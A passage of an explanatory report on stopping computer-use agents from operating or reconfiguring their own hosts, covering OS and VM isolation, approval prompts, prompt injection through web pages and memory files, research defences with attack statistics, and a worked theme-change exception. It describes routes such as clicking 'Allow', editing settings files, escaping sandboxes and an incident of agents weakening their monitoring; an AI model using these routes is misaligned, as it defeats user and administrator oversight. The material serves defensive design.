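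Many of the alternatives are less like such a test. Yang and colleagues compare their benchmark with 16 others. Six of those only ask a model questions, without giving it a computer to operate, and only one of the 16, a study of pop-up attacks, used a virtual machine.

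## Enforcing the restriction outside the model

Nobody has measured how often agents try to change their hosts, so a user has to plan for an attempt. The outcome depends on what enforces the restriction: the model's training, the host's code, the operating system, or a boundary between two accounts or machines.

| Where the restriction sits | What it stops | What disables it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
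| Training and instructions | Some attempts, before the agent makes them | Injected text, a forgotten instruction, a restriction the agent takes for a fault | Refusals of harmless work |
| The host's code | Actions the host recognises as forbidden | Looser settings, a case the check misses, changes to the host | Prompts, and refusals of some useful actions |
| The operating system | Access to files, networks and protected windows, whichever program tries | Rights the user has granted, administrator rights, a flaw in the system | Ordinary commands that fail |
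| A separate account or machine | Access to anything on the other side | Shared folders and credentials, a flaw in the boundary | No access to the user's own apps and accounts |

Only training and instructions can keep an agent from trying to operate its host, and they can cover cases for which nobody wrote a rule. For example, an agent that has learned to leave its host alone may also leave alone a settings file that every check has missed. But *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment training and injection detectors reduce the risk without guaranteeing anything. It concludes that designers should treat the agent as potentially malicious and enforce the rules outside the program that runs it.

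Training is still useful alongside other protections. In a hypothetical case where training reduced attempts to one task in 1,000 and the host's check missed one attempt in 50, an attempt would succeed in about one task in 50,000. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. They may not be if the check is a reviewing model, because the same hostile text could persuade both models. A file permission combines better with training because text on a web page can't change it.

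The host can apply the most detailed rules, such as the ban on operating terminals, because it can compare each tool call with the user's request. But it usually runs as an ordinary program in the user's account. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that an extension might overwrite a helper script or change which program a command name refers to. The host would then approve a familiar command that runs a different program.

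The operating system can catch that substitute program, because its limits apply to every process inside a sandbox. Its rules are cruder, though. A kernel, the core of an operating system, controls objects such as files, processes and network connections (*AgentKernel*, 2026). It can block a write to config.toml, but it has no rule that distinguishes a click on "Save" from a click on "Allow".

### Separate accounts and virtual machines

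If the agent runs under a separate user account, ordinary file permissions can keep it out of the user's settings, credentials and logs. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) used a similar arrangement in one experiment, in which a supervising program installed the controls and the agent's operations then ran under their own user ID. If the two accounts also have separate desktops, the agent normally cannot click in the user's windows.

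A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, is a stronger boundary than a container or a sandboxing tool such as bubblewrap or Seatbelt. According to *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a small virtual machine for coding agents on the Mac, containers and these tools share the kernel of the machine they run on. A flaw in that kernel could defeat them. Virtual machines have flaws too, and Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents escaped both kinds of isolation through bugs and misconfigurations.

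If the host and the agent share a virtual machine, the user's other files are safe, but the agent can still reach the host's settings. Keeping the host outside and running only the agent's actions inside protects the settings too.

Nvidia's OpenShell, a program for running agents under policies, separates the two in this way. Abdollahi and colleagues describe a small process in the agent's sandbox that forwards each network request to a supervisor outside. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor adds any credentials the request needs and opens the connection. The sandbox has no other route to the network. In the running example, if the policy left out the package server, the agent could not get its download even by rewriting every file in its sandbox.

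These arrangements suit coding tasks better than office work. An agent that files receipts from the user's email needs access to that account, and each folder or sign-in the user shares removes part of the boundary. *SideKernel* reports that most users of coding agents run no sandbox, though it calls the evidence anecdotal. It presumably means separate sandbox products, since Codex has a sandbox on by default.

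### Integrity levels on Windows

Windows assigns each running program an integrity level, and User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) stops programs from sending input to others at a higher level. Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)* documents a function that generates keystrokes and clicks, and states that it can reach only programs at an equal or lower level.

Windows protects its own consent dialog this way. According to Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies*, the dialog, which asks the user whether to continue when a task needs administrator rights, runs at a higher level so that malicious software cannot simulate the user's answer. A click from an ordinary agent would fail, but the function doesn't report that UIPI was the cause, so the agent might see an unchanged screen and keep trying.

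A host's approval prompt has no such protection by default. Microsoft's *User Account Control* explains that UIPI does not block messages between programs at the same level, and the program that sends the agent's clicks normally runs at the same level as the host's window. Lowering that program's level would protect the host but also cut the agent off from most of the apps it needs, because they run at the host's level too.

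A vendor could instead have a separate program at a higher privilege level draw the approval prompt. The agent could then operate ordinary apps but not the prompt. This would complicate installation, and any flaw in the new program would be more serious because of its privileges.

It would also create a problem for people who use screen readers and similar tools, which have to operate protected windows on the user's behalf. Windows has an exception for them called UIAccess. The program must carry a digital signature, sit in a secure folder and request the access in a file that describes the application. Its reach then depends on who starts it:

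- If an administrator starts it, it can operate windows at the high level.
- If anyone else starts it, it cannot.
- In neither case can it operate windows that run at the system level.

Microsoft tells developers to use UIAccess only for assistive technology. An agent host with this privilege could click in windows where UIPI would otherwise block its input, so administrators have good reason to check for UIAccess before approving a host.

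Android makes a similar distinction between assistive tools and other software. In Android 14 and later, an app can mark parts of its window as sensitive. Services that use Android's accessibility features but are not accessibility tools cannot read or operate those parts. It would make sense to mark approval prompts as sensitive.

### Permissions on macOS

macOS relies more on the user's consent to individual apps. When it introduced macOS Catalina, Apple told developers that screen recording would need the user's consent and that users would have control over synthetic input, meaning clicks and keystrokes generated by software. mackuba.eu's *Advances in macOS Security*, a set of notes on an Apple developer talk, adds that apps also need confirmation to monitor the keyboard.

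The host decides which apps an agent may operate. If its check failed, the agent could use any ordinary app, because the macOS permissions alone do not block it from a particular app.

Before macOS 15, a user's consent to screen recording lasted until the user changed it. Since then, the system has periodically reminded users that an app may record the screen, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025), which also describes many criticisms and persistent bugs. The reminder might help someone who tried computer use once and forgot about it, but someone who uses it every day has to keep dismissing the dialog.

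macOS treats its own privacy prompts differently from an app's. It is supposed to block synthetic clicks on them, but SecurityWeek (2019) reported a flaw in the handling of code signatures that let software get such clicks through by subverting a trusted application. OpenAI's separate ban on approving these prompts is therefore useful even though macOS has its own protection. If the system's block fails again, a well-behaved host will still refuse to send the click.

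### Telling the user's clicks from the agent's

An operating system can protect its own prompts by refusing all software-generated input. A host's prompt is harder to protect because the system would have to accept the user's click and reject the agent's.

Clicks generated by software and clicks from a physical mouse look much alike by the time they reach a window. Microsoft's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* (2010) explains that SendInput works at the bottom of the input system, through the same mechanism that keyboard and mouse drivers use. Even if Windows marked each generated click, the mark would show only that software had produced it. People who control the computer by voice also approve prompts with generated clicks, so a host that rejected all such clicks would prevent them from approving prompts.

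The host or its terminal holds the permission, so the permission doesn't identify the agent either. When Screen Recording fails in Claude Code, Anthropic tells users to check that "your terminal app" appears in the System Settings list, which has no separate entry for Claude. Other programs started from the same terminal, including a script that Claude runs, may be able to use the same permission, and their clicks would not go through Claude Code's approval of individual apps.

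The host can enforce the restriction more easily than the operating system because it sends the agent's clicks itself, so it doesn't have to tell them apart from the user's by inspecting them. Before sending a click, it can look up which window is where the click would land and refuse if the window is its own. The user's clicks never pass through this check, so the user can still answer the prompt.

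This restriction protects a host only from its own agents. If Codex and Claude Code are both running, each can block its own agent's clicks in its own window, but neither has a record of the clicks the other sends. To stop those clicks, the rules would have to cover other companies' hosts, or the prompt would have to appear somewhere that ordinary input cannot reach.

### Keeping a window out of screenshots

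Windows lets a program exclude its own window from screen capture. Microsoft's *SetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)* describes one option that captures the window without its content and another, available since a 2020 release of Windows 10, that omits the window entirely. A program can apply these options only to its own windows, so a host can hide its prompts but cannot use this function to hide a password manager or another company's host.

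Microsoft says the function does not guarantee protection. In an earlier post, Microsoft (2013) called it "just an obstacle, not a security measure", useful mainly against accidental disclosure. Much of its purpose in an agent host is to prevent accidents, such as the agent reading its own output as new evidence. The weakness matters more if the user relies on the function to keep a secret from the agent.

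Hiding a window from capture doesn't stop clicks from landing on it, and could make a mistaken click more likely. If the approval prompt covers part of a text editor but the screenshot shows the editor underneath, the agent may aim at a button in the editor and press "Allow" instead. A blank rectangle would at least show that something was there. A host that hides its window should also check where each click will land.

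### The stop key, the lock and managed settings

When Claude Code takes control of the screen, a macOS notification appears with the instruction to press Esc to stop. As of June 2026, pressing Esc in any app or Ctrl+C in the terminal ended the current action immediately. Claude Code also restored the apps it had hidden, and a second notification appeared when Claude was done.

The user can press Esc to stop the agent, but the key usually also cancels the dialog in front. Claude Code intercepts it, so injected instructions can't make the agent cancel a dialog with it, and the user can stop the agent without accidentally cancelling something in the app.

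A stop key works only if someone is watching. It can interrupt a long series of actions after the first mistake, but it probably won't stop a single click on "Allow", because the click takes less time than a person needs to react.

The machine-wide lock keeps one session from moving a window just before another clicks on it. A second Claude Code session that tries to control the screen gets a message identifying the session that holds the lock. If that session crashes, Claude Code detects that the session's process has ended and releases the lock. Anthropic describes the lock only for Claude Code sessions, so another company's agent could presumably still move the pointer.

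An agent acting as the user may be able to loosen any restriction that the user can. Managed settings prevent this by reserving the choice for an administrator, but the host still has to enforce them. The list of protected paths includes the location where Claude Code stores its copy of managed settings, so on machines with that copy, the administrator's rule depends partly on the same checks as the user's. A managed setting also applies only to the host that reads it, so an agent or user who can start a different host can avoid it. To prevent that, an administrator needs the operating system to control which programs may run. Administrator control inconveniences people with unusual but legitimate work, such as developers of terminal software, who have to wait for the administrator to change a rule.

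### Checking a click against the user's intent

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, a system meant to control clicks with the kind of exact rules that can be applied to structured tools. Before anyone uses the app, a language model reads its source code, finds what each button does and drafts rules for it, which developers can correct.

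The rules depend on what the user asks for. If the user asks the agent to clean up temporary files, the agent may delete a file only if it is in a temporary folder and old enough. If the user asks it to remove a particular file, the agent may do so only if the user named the file and the file is not critical to the system.

Each click then goes through several steps:

1. When the user makes a request, a language model selects the matching intents from a prepared list.
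2. When the agent asks to click at a position, CSAgent finds the button there in the system's description of the screen.
3. It looks up the rules for that button and intent, and collects the current values they refer to, such as the file's location.
4. If every rule holds, the click goes ahead. Otherwise CSAgent asks the user or gives the agent a hint about what went wrong.

In symbols, let P(f, i) be the set of rules for function f under intent i, and v the current values. CSAgent allows f only if

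r(v) is true for every rule r in P(f, i).

CSAgent doesn't apply its rules to functions classed as harmless, and it requires the user's confirmation for those classed as dangerous. A vendor could use CSAgent on its own host and give the "Allow" button a rule that no intent satisfies. Agents could then never press the button, but the user still could, because the user's clicks don't go through CSAgent.

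Gong and colleagues tested three types of agent. The comparison system used a language model to write new rules before each action. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Benchmark and type of agent | No protection | Rules written before each action | CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, structured tools | 47.18% | 4.82% | 1.97% |
| AgentBench, shell commands | Not given | 1.00% | 0.11% |
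| AndroidWorld, screen control | Not given | 5.09% | 1.21% |

The paper's figure of 99.36% of attacks blocked comes from the geometric mean of the last column, 0.64%. The column's ordinary average is about 1.1%, which is still low. The ordinary average delay across the three benchmarks must be at least 16%, more than twice the reported average of 6.83%, because the delay was 48.46% on AgentDojo and below 5% on the other two.

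CSAgent also reduced the agents' task success by 9.33% on average. On AgentDojo under attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 53.75% to 35.48%. Some of that loss occurred because the test ended a task as soon as CSAgent refused an action. In a real product, the user could approve the action or the agent could try something else.

The attacks on the shell and screen agents were easier to block than real ones might be. The researchers paired user requests with actions that didn't match them, and the paper does not describe attackers who adapted to the rules. They report that one round of corrections blocked every remaining attack on those two benchmarks, but they made the corrections after seeing the failures, so the result is weak evidence about new attacks.

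The paper also gives a proof that CSAgent never allows an unsafe action. The proof assumes that every sensitive function has rules covering all the conditions for its safe use, but Gong and colleagues concede elsewhere that complete rules are unrealistic. They also assume that the agent's host works correctly and checks with CSAgent before each action. If an agent altered the host, the host could skip this check, so something other than CSAgent would have to protect the host's code.

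### Planning before looking at the screen

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) prevent the model that chooses the actions from seeing the screen. This planning model receives the user's request and writes a complete program, with branches for whatever might appear. A second model looks at the screenshots and can answer the program's queries, but it cannot add steps.

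Suppose the task is to download a form from a website. The plan might include steps to check for a cookie banner, click to close it if there is one, and search for the download link. For each step, the second model describes the screen, another call compares the description with what the plan expects, and an ordinary program follows the matching branch. An instruction on the web page to open the host's settings would have no effect, because the plan contains no such step and the planner never reads the page.

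The plans have to be long, averaging 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for plans on AgentDojo, where the agent uses structured tools. The method used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and a variant that called the planner again at every step used 29.6 times as many.

Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks. This figure comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 tasks, apparently those it had solved without the defence. A task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the protected agent solved 28.4%. A user who gets one attempt would therefore lose much more performance than the 57% figure suggests, unless the product could reliably choose among several plans.

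The success rate of UI-TARS, a small model, seemed to rise from 24.4% to 29.0% of all tasks. The higher figure comes from allowing three attempts and including 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as successes by default. With the same 30 tasks included but only first attempts counted, the rate is about 22%.

The design also lets attackers influence the agent through what the paper calls branch steering. They can change what the screen shows so that the second model gives a false answer, and the program then follows a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure and asking an independent model, but each defence failed against some of their attacks.

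Branch steering matters for a host's prompts because the plan gets each click's position from the model that interprets the screen. If that model misidentified the host's "Allow" button as the button that closes a cookie banner, a legitimate step to close the banner would instead approve the agent's action. The host would still need to check which window each click would reach.

### Checks in protected hardware

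Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which keeps the program's memory private even from the operating system. Much of the work on TEEs aims to protect a program from whoever runs the machine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, concentrates on attackers with privileged access to the infrastructure. Keeping an agent from operating its host application is the opposite problem, because the checks need protection from the agent they supervise.

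*Constraining Host-Level Abuse in Self-Hosted Computer-Use Agents via TEE-Backed Isolation* (2026) proposes a design for agents such as OpenClaw that people run on their own machines. Ordinary work stays on the user's machine under restrictions. For security-critical operations, a protected cloud service classifies the request, decides whether to authorise it and produces a record. Trusted components on the user's machine then verify the command before running it. An agent that altered the local host would still lack valid authorisation for those operations.

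The prototype uses OpenClaw and Intel's TDX hardware. According to the paper, it blocked unsafe or forbidden operations before they ran, and allowed work still functioned. The paper describes the overhead as "deployment-dependent", which is plausible for a design that consults a remote service, but a user can't tell from that how long a click would take.

*AgenTEE* (2026) isolates an agent's components from one another on Arm hardware and reports less than 5.15% overhead compared with running them normally. Abdollahi and colleagues also use Arm's technology, but put the agent and its supervisor in separate protected virtual machines. The agent's machine has only two connections, one for files and one for network traffic, and the supervisor handles both. So even an agent that took over its whole virtual machine would have to send each request through the supervisor.

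The performance loss depends on what the agent does. It was less than 15% for file operations and short network messages, but the capacity for large transfers fell by 51% to 70%. The researchers argue that this would have little effect on typical agent tasks. They ran the tests on a development board that approximates the intended hardware, so the figures for real products may differ.

The design also keeps copies of log evidence in an external record that accepts only additions. An agent that later compromised the supervisor could add false entries, but an investigator could detect changes to the old ones. This is relevant to incidents like the one OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents weakened their own monitoring.

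Hardware isolation does not improve the policy it enforces. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of authorised services from their guarantees. If the policy allows connections to the package server, the agent repairing the failing test can download a harmful package from it, and the supervisor will record the connection as approved.

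## How a narrow exception is specified

A total ban on operating the host also blocks work that few people would object to. For example, a user who finds the screen too bright might ask the agent to switch to a dark theme. Under OpenAI's June 2026 ban, Codex could not do this in its own window, so the user would have to find the menu. That takes a few seconds, but other tasks are harder to do without:

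- An agent waiting for a slow test run may need to schedule a check for later.
- An agent that has worked out how to run a project's tests may need to save the command for the next session.
- Diagnosing a fault in the host often means changing something, such as turning off an extension, to see whether the fault goes away.
- A developer who builds a host may want an agent to test the new version, including its approval prompts.

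OpenAI has built dedicated features for the first two. Help Net Security's *Codex can now operate between apps. Where are the boundaries?* (2026) reported in April that Codex could schedule future work for itself and resume a task days or weeks later. The same update previewed a memory feature that stores the user's preferences, corrections and information from earlier tasks. According to OpenAI's *Codex for almost everything*, Codex also uses this memory to suggest what to work on next. An agent can use features like these without clicking in the host's window.

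A new build is better tested on a separate machine than through an exception. If the build runs in a virtual machine with its own settings, an agent outside can click on anything in it, including "Allow", because those approvals only affect the virtual machine. OpenAI advises developers not to give an agent's container their personal files, their credentials or the Docker socket, which lets a program control Docker itself. Testing on the user's own desktop is riskier because a test build may well share its bundle identifier with the installed host, and an administrator's rule that admitted one would then also admit the other.

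### The parts of an exception

An exception permits one bounded action in an area otherwise closed to the agent. Its author has to settle eight things:

| Part | A narrow answer | What can happen if the rule leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | One session of one agent | A helper or another session uses the permission |
| Object | One named setting | The agent changes a neighbouring setting |
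| Operation | Replace the current value | The agent deletes or moves the settings file |
| Values | Three listed themes | The agent supplies a value with side effects, such as a path to a file |
| Duration | One hour | The permission outlasts the task |
| Authority | The user of this machine | A downloaded project's settings grant the permission |
| Record | An entry for each use, with the old value | Nobody can trace or undo a change |
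| Revocation | A switch that applies from the next request | The user withdraws the permission but a running session keeps it |

Products usually split these parts across several controls. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four. Role controls limit which members can use a connected app, the app's provider determines which account and permissions are connected, action controls determine which actions are available, and a fourth control determines when ChatGPT asks before acting. None of these, as described, limits the values an action may carry.

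Some permissions cover a whole class of actions. OpenAI's *Beheerdersinstellingen beveiliging en naleving voor plugins en apps*, the Dutch edition of a guide for administrators, lists four levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. A theme change would presumably count as low-risk, but so would many other actions, and a user who chooses that level can't allow only some of them.

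Codex's network rules are an example of exceptions that must name an exact object. According to OpenAI, in June 2026 these rules blocked connections to the user's own machine and private network by default. A user could allow one such destination by entering its exact address, but not by using a wildcard pattern. If an allowed name resolved to a private address, Codex still blocked the connection. Codex therefore checked the destination as well as the name, as Claude Code does for files when it checks symbolic links.

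An exception can also depend on who made the object. In auto mode, Anthropic lets Claude delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session. Claude may also reword the latest commit's message if it made that commit during the session and the rewording adds no new changes. These exceptions leave the user's earlier work alone, and the host doesn't have to assess the value of each job or commit.

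The narrowest documented exception gives a single command access to specific hosts (network addresses). Sandboxed commands in auto mode have no network access by default, but Claude can name the hosts that a command needs. The classifier reviews the command and the named hosts together, and if it approves, Claude Code opens those hosts for that command only. The agent that needs a package for its failing test could then reach the package server during the installation, but its next command would start without network access again. An allow rule for the command isn't enough to open the hosts.

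Specifying who can grant an exception can be harder than specifying how long it lasts. The classifier ignores its settings block in a project's own files, because a downloaded repository or a build step could otherwise add exceptions. However, Anthropic warns that one developer's exception can override some of the organisation's block rules. To set a limit that no developer's exception can override, an administrator has to use a deny rule in managed settings.

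### Why a command is narrower than a click

A command that accepts only three theme names has three possible results. An agent allowed five clicks in a hypothetical settings window with 40 controls can choose among 40⁵ sequences, or about 102 million. Most would do no harm, but some would turn off approval prompts, and the host would have to recognise every sequence that did.

A command can also give the agent no way to name a different object. A theme command, for example, might have no field for a file or another setting, whereas Hardy's compiler let users name any file for its output.

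This advantage disappears if the inputs are too broad. A command called "change preference" that accepts any setting and any value grants about as much access as permission to edit the settings file. A command that accepts arbitrary code for the host to run grants even more.

An agent can also bypass the limits of a structured tool by clicking. jxnl.co's *Three ways Codex can use a computer* (2026) describes a task in which Codex read feedback in Slack and produced a new version of a video. The Slack integration could not upload files, so Codex used computer use to click "Add file" and post the video. The user wanted this result. But an integration may lack an upload function because nobody has built one or because an administrator doesn't want files to leave the company, and an agent that can click "Add file" can upload the file in either case.

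OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that websites can provide named tools as an alternative to clicking, and that users can open a list showing whether the tools can read information or make changes. A host could publish a similar list of its own functions for agents, so users could see what an exception covers before they agree to it.

### Working files inside Claude Code's protected folder

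Claude Code's general rule for protected paths covers the .claude folder, but Claude needs to write some files there during its normal work. In November 2026, Anthropic listed several exceptions.

One exception covers Claude's own worktrees. A worktree is an extra working copy of a Git repository that lets an agent work on one branch while the user works on another. If Claude needed approval for each edit there, worktrees would be of little use. Most files in a worktree are ordinary source code and carry the same risk as the originals. But a worktree also contains the project's copies of sensitive files such as .mcp.json, and an exception for the whole folder would leave these unprotected. It is safer to exempt the source code and keep applying the list of protected names inside the worktree.

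Plan files carry a different risk because the user's consent depends on them. In plan mode, Claude writes a plan and the user approves it, often switching the session to auto mode with the same keystroke. If the file changed after the user read it, the approval would no longer match the plan. The exception covers only the current session's plan files, so one session can't use it to rewrite another's plan. The session could still change its own plan after approval, so a host could keep a copy of the approved text and work from that.

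A background session may also write in its own scratch folder, which has the session's ID in its path. This is the safest of the exceptions as long as no other program loads or runs files from the folder. A background session might run with nobody watching, so private data could remain in the folder unnoticed after the task ends. The host can prevent this by emptying the folder when the session finishes.

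### Memory that later sessions read

The remaining exceptions allow Claude to write Markdown (plain-text) memory files to the project's memory folder and to subagents' own memory folders.

Claude Code keeps a project's memory under the same parent folder as its session transcripts, so an exception for the parent folder would also let an agent rewrite the record of what it had done. Limiting the exception to Markdown files in the memory folder excludes the transcripts.

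However, the exception does not limit what the files may contain. For example, a web page about the failing test might falsely claim that the project gets its packages from a certain server. If the agent believes the claim and saves it in a note, a later session will read the note as something an earlier session learned, without seeing the web page that would have made the claim look doubtful. If the note is phrased as an instruction, the later session may follow it.

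The number of later sessions matters as much as the danger in any one of them. If a planted note has a 2% chance of causing a harmful action in each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in 50 sessions is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The 2% is invented, but the calculation shows why a write deserves more care than its immediate effect suggests. Claude Code can also keep a subagent's memory in the project folder, and if a team commits it to the repository, a colleague's agent may read it too.

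A misleading note in a memory file doesn't change the host's permissions. Anthropic doesn't list memory files among the classifier's inputs, so a note could lead Claude to try a bad installation without also leading the classifier to approve it. This protection is weaker for actions that skip the classifier, such as ordinary edits to source code.

Claude Code removes both memory exceptions in a session started with the "restricted" option, so the option is a sensible choice for work on a stranger's repository.

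A host could narrow its memory exception by storing common facts as fields. For example, a field for the test command could accept only commands already defined in the project's build file. Many useful notes won't fit a field, so the host would still need some free text. It could label each free-text note with the session in which the agent wrote it and the pages the agent had read in that session, and delete the note after a month unless the user chose to keep it.

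### Permission to edit settings for one session

Claude Code can offer, in a prompt, permission to edit the .claude folder for the session. This permission specifies the agent, folder, operation and duration, but not which values Claude may write. If a user accepts because Claude needs to correct one line in a skill, Claude can also edit the permission rules in the same folder.

Those edits remain after the session ends. If the permission lasts ten minutes, a rule that Claude adds in that time stays in the settings file until someone removes it. A time limit works well for access that leaves nothing behind, such as a network connection. For a settings file, the host also needs either to limit what the agent can write or to restore the earlier version afterwards.

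An allow rule cannot replace this permission, so users have to grant it again in each session, and a forgotten grant lasts only until the session ends. A good use for it would be a session devoted to the settings, with no web pages or unfamiliar files, after which the user reviews what changed.

Auto mode has a narrower kind of approval for actions that the classifier has blocked. A user can clear many blocks by telling Claude to go ahead, but the message has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch whose history the command would overwrite. If the user names the branch, the approval normally covers only that push, unless the user said it also applies to later ones.

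### Drafts that the host writes

Claude Code's command for drafting a list of trusted destinations is called /auto-mode-setup. Anthropic described the sequence in October 2026:

1. The user runs the command, or accepts an offer to run it after auto mode has blocked several actions.
2. Claude Code reads the project's documentation and settings, along with certain details of recent commands.
3. It drafts a list of trusted destinations, and sometimes rules for the classifier as well.
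4. The user accepts or discards the whole draft.
5. If the user accepts, Claude Code writes the entries to the user's settings file.

A sound way to let a model help with its own restrictions is for the model to propose the text, the user to accept or reject it, and the host to write only the accepted draft. No session then needs general permission to edit the settings folder.

The values are written in ordinary prose, which the classifier interprets, so the host cannot check them against a list. The draft also draws on the project's README, which a stranger may have written, so a misleading README might influence what the draft describes as trusted. Only the user's review would catch this, and the user has to accept or reject all the entries together. A user who wants most of a draft can accept it and then edit the file by hand.

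Revocation is just as coarse, because a reset command removes all of the user's auto mode entries, including those the user wrote personally, and restores the built-in defaults. It leaves the administrator's entries in place. A host that gave each accepted draft its own identifier could remove one draft and keep the rest.

### OpenAI's locked-screen use

Locked use lets Codex operate apps on a Mac after its screen has locked. OpenAI announced it on 21 May 2026, according to MacRumors, and OpenAI still referred to it in November. It is an exception to the Mac's lock screen and does not lift the ban on operating Codex itself. In May, OpenAI described it as working like this:

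1. The user turns on locked use in Codex's settings, and Codex installs a plug-in that takes part in unlocking the Mac.
2. The Mac locks, and the user later starts a task from a connected device.
3. When the task needs an app, Codex checks whether the attempt to unlock belongs to an active, trusted computer-use turn.
4. If it does, Codex temporarily unlocks the Mac and covers every display. Otherwise it refuses, and asks the user to unlock the Mac by hand if necessary.
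5. If someone uses the keyboard or pointer, Codex locks the Mac again. It then pauses automatic unlocking until the user unlocks the Mac manually.

This exception specifies more of the eight parts than most do. Only Codex can use it, only to unlock this Mac, and only during an active turn. The authorisation applies to the current attempt and soon expires, though OpenAI doesn't say how long it lasts. Codex covers the displays so that a passer-by can't read the user's screen, and it responds to local input so that a passer-by can't take over the unlocked desktop.

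Once the Mac is unlocked, what Codex can do in apps depends on the user's app approvals, including any saved as "Always allow", and not on the time limit. Someone who approved an email app while at their desk might not want Codex to use it while they are out. It makes sense to review saved approvals before turning on locked use. Users can remove them on the computer use settings page in the ChatGPT desktop app.

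OpenAI doesn't mention a log of each unlock in its description of the safeguards. A log would help a user who returns to a relocked Mac and wants to know whether someone touched the keyboard.

An administrator can prevent members from turning on locked use, but OpenAI says this restriction does not stop it where it is already on. To turn it off everywhere, the administrator has to ask members to turn it off or disable computer use altogether, which presumably stops locked use as well. A better control would check the administrator's current setting at each attempt to unlock.

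### Commands for the host and exceptions for its window

Some agents already have commands that act on the application that runs them. Claude Code gives Claude a tool named EndConversation, which presumably ends the current conversation. The user's deny and ask rules don't apply to it as long as Claude has at least one other tool, so the vendor's choice overrides the user's. This exception is tolerable if the tool only ends the conversation, because it then gives the agent no new access.

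Scheduling is a more powerful host function, and OpenAI's products set it up in different ways. In *ChatGPT agent*, the user waits for a task to finish and then sets it to repeat daily, weekly or monthly, so the user has seen it run once before scheduling it. A single page lists all recurring tasks, and the user can review, change or cancel them there.

Because Codex can schedule work for itself, the exception should also limit scheduled tasks. Each task should have fixed instructions, an end date, and no wider permissions when it runs than the agent had when it made the schedule. The exception should also specify carefully how long an approval lasts. OpenAI lets an ordinary website approval last for one turn or one thread (a conversation), and Help Net Security reported that scheduled tasks can reuse an existing thread. If approvals carry over to those runs, approval for "one thread" could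 last for weeks.

No vendor appears to have documented an exception that lets an agent operate its own host's window. OpenAI's ban includes none. OpenWork, another desktop host, had a similar restriction in September 2026. Its computer use feature did not operate terminal apps, system permission settings or OpenWork itself, and it did not offer persistent app approvals. The ban is therefore not unique to OpenAI, though two products are too few to show how common it is.

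The closest thing to an exception may be in Claude Code's auto mode, which by default blocks Claude from sending keystrokes to its own tmux pane. Anthropic divides the classifier's block rules into hard ones, which apply whatever the user wants, and soft ones, which an explicit request can override. In October, it listed data exfiltration under the built-in hard rules and bypassing auto mode under the soft ones. If the keystroke rule is also soft, a user could override it by asking for the exact keystrokes. Anthropic doesn't present this as a way to operate the host, and a user who needs one setting changed would be safer changing it themselves.

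### Letting an agent change the colour theme

A theme command could give the user a dark screen without any exception for the window. Suppose that a host comes with three themes, called light, dark and high-contrast. At 14:00 the user opens the settings page, which remains closed to agents, and allows session A to change the theme until 15:00. The host saves this as a grant, a small record that holds the session, the expiry time and the name of the user who gave it. The host then handles each request under the following rule:

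```
THEMES = light, dark, high-contrast

when an agent sends a host command:
    session = the session that the host received it from
    grant   = the user's theme grant for that session

    if the command is not "set_theme":        refuse
    if its only field is not "theme":         refuse
    if the theme is not in THEMES:            refuse
    if there is no grant:                     refuse
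    if the user has revoked the grant:        refuse
    if the grant has expired:                 refuse

    old = the current theme
    log the time, session, grant, old theme and new theme
    if the log entry was not saved:           refuse
    set the current theme to the new theme
    reply "done"

to refuse:
    change nothing
    try to log the request and the reason
    tell the agent the reason
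```

The host identifies the session by its connection and ignores any name the agent supplies. Otherwise, session B could use session A's grant by claiming to be session A.

Four requests arrive from session A during the afternoon:

| Time | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | set_theme, with theme = dark | Allowed |
| 14:10 | set_theme, with theme = dark and approvals = off | Refused, because of the second field |
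| 14:20 | set_theme, with theme = the path of a downloaded theme file | Refused, because the value is not in the list |
| 15:20 | set_theme, with theme = light | Refused, because the grant has expired |

The 14:05 request passes every test. The command is set_theme, its only field is the theme, and dark is one of the three allowed values. Session A has a grant that the user has not revoked and that expires in 55 minutes. The host logs the change from light to dark and then makes the change itself, so the agent never needs write access to the settings file.

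At 14:10 the agent requests a permitted theme but adds a second setting that would turn off approvals. Some programs ignore fields they don't recognise, but others pass every field to a general function that saves settings, and those would apply the change. The host prevents this by refusing any request with an extra field, even though it would have accepted the theme alone.

The refusal at 14:20 matters because a custom theme could do harm. In some applications, a theme is part of an extension that can run code. Even a file containing only colours could make the text of an approval prompt the same colour as its background. The three built-in themes avoid both problems if the vendor has checked that every prompt is readable in each.

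The last request would have succeeded half an hour earlier. The host checks the expiry time on each request, so the permission ends even if session A is still running. If the user had revoked the grant at 14:30, any request after that would have failed in the same way.

The order in which the host logs and makes the change also matters. If the host writes the log entry first and crashes before changing the theme, the log will show a change that never happened, which a user can check by looking at the screen. If the host changes the theme first, a crash could leave a change with no record.

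This rule does not stop an agent from switching between light and dark hundreds of times a minute. That could make the host unusable, and a flashing screen can be dangerous for people with photosensitive epilepsy. A limit of, say, five changes an hour would prevent this. The agent could also switch off a high-contrast theme that the user needs to read the screen. Revoking the grant would not restore the theme, so the host should offer a button that restores the old value from the log.

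The command is safe only while the host still blocks both the agent's clicks in the host's window and its direct edits to the settings file. Otherwise, the agent could change the theme, and everything stored with it, without sending a request that these tests would check.

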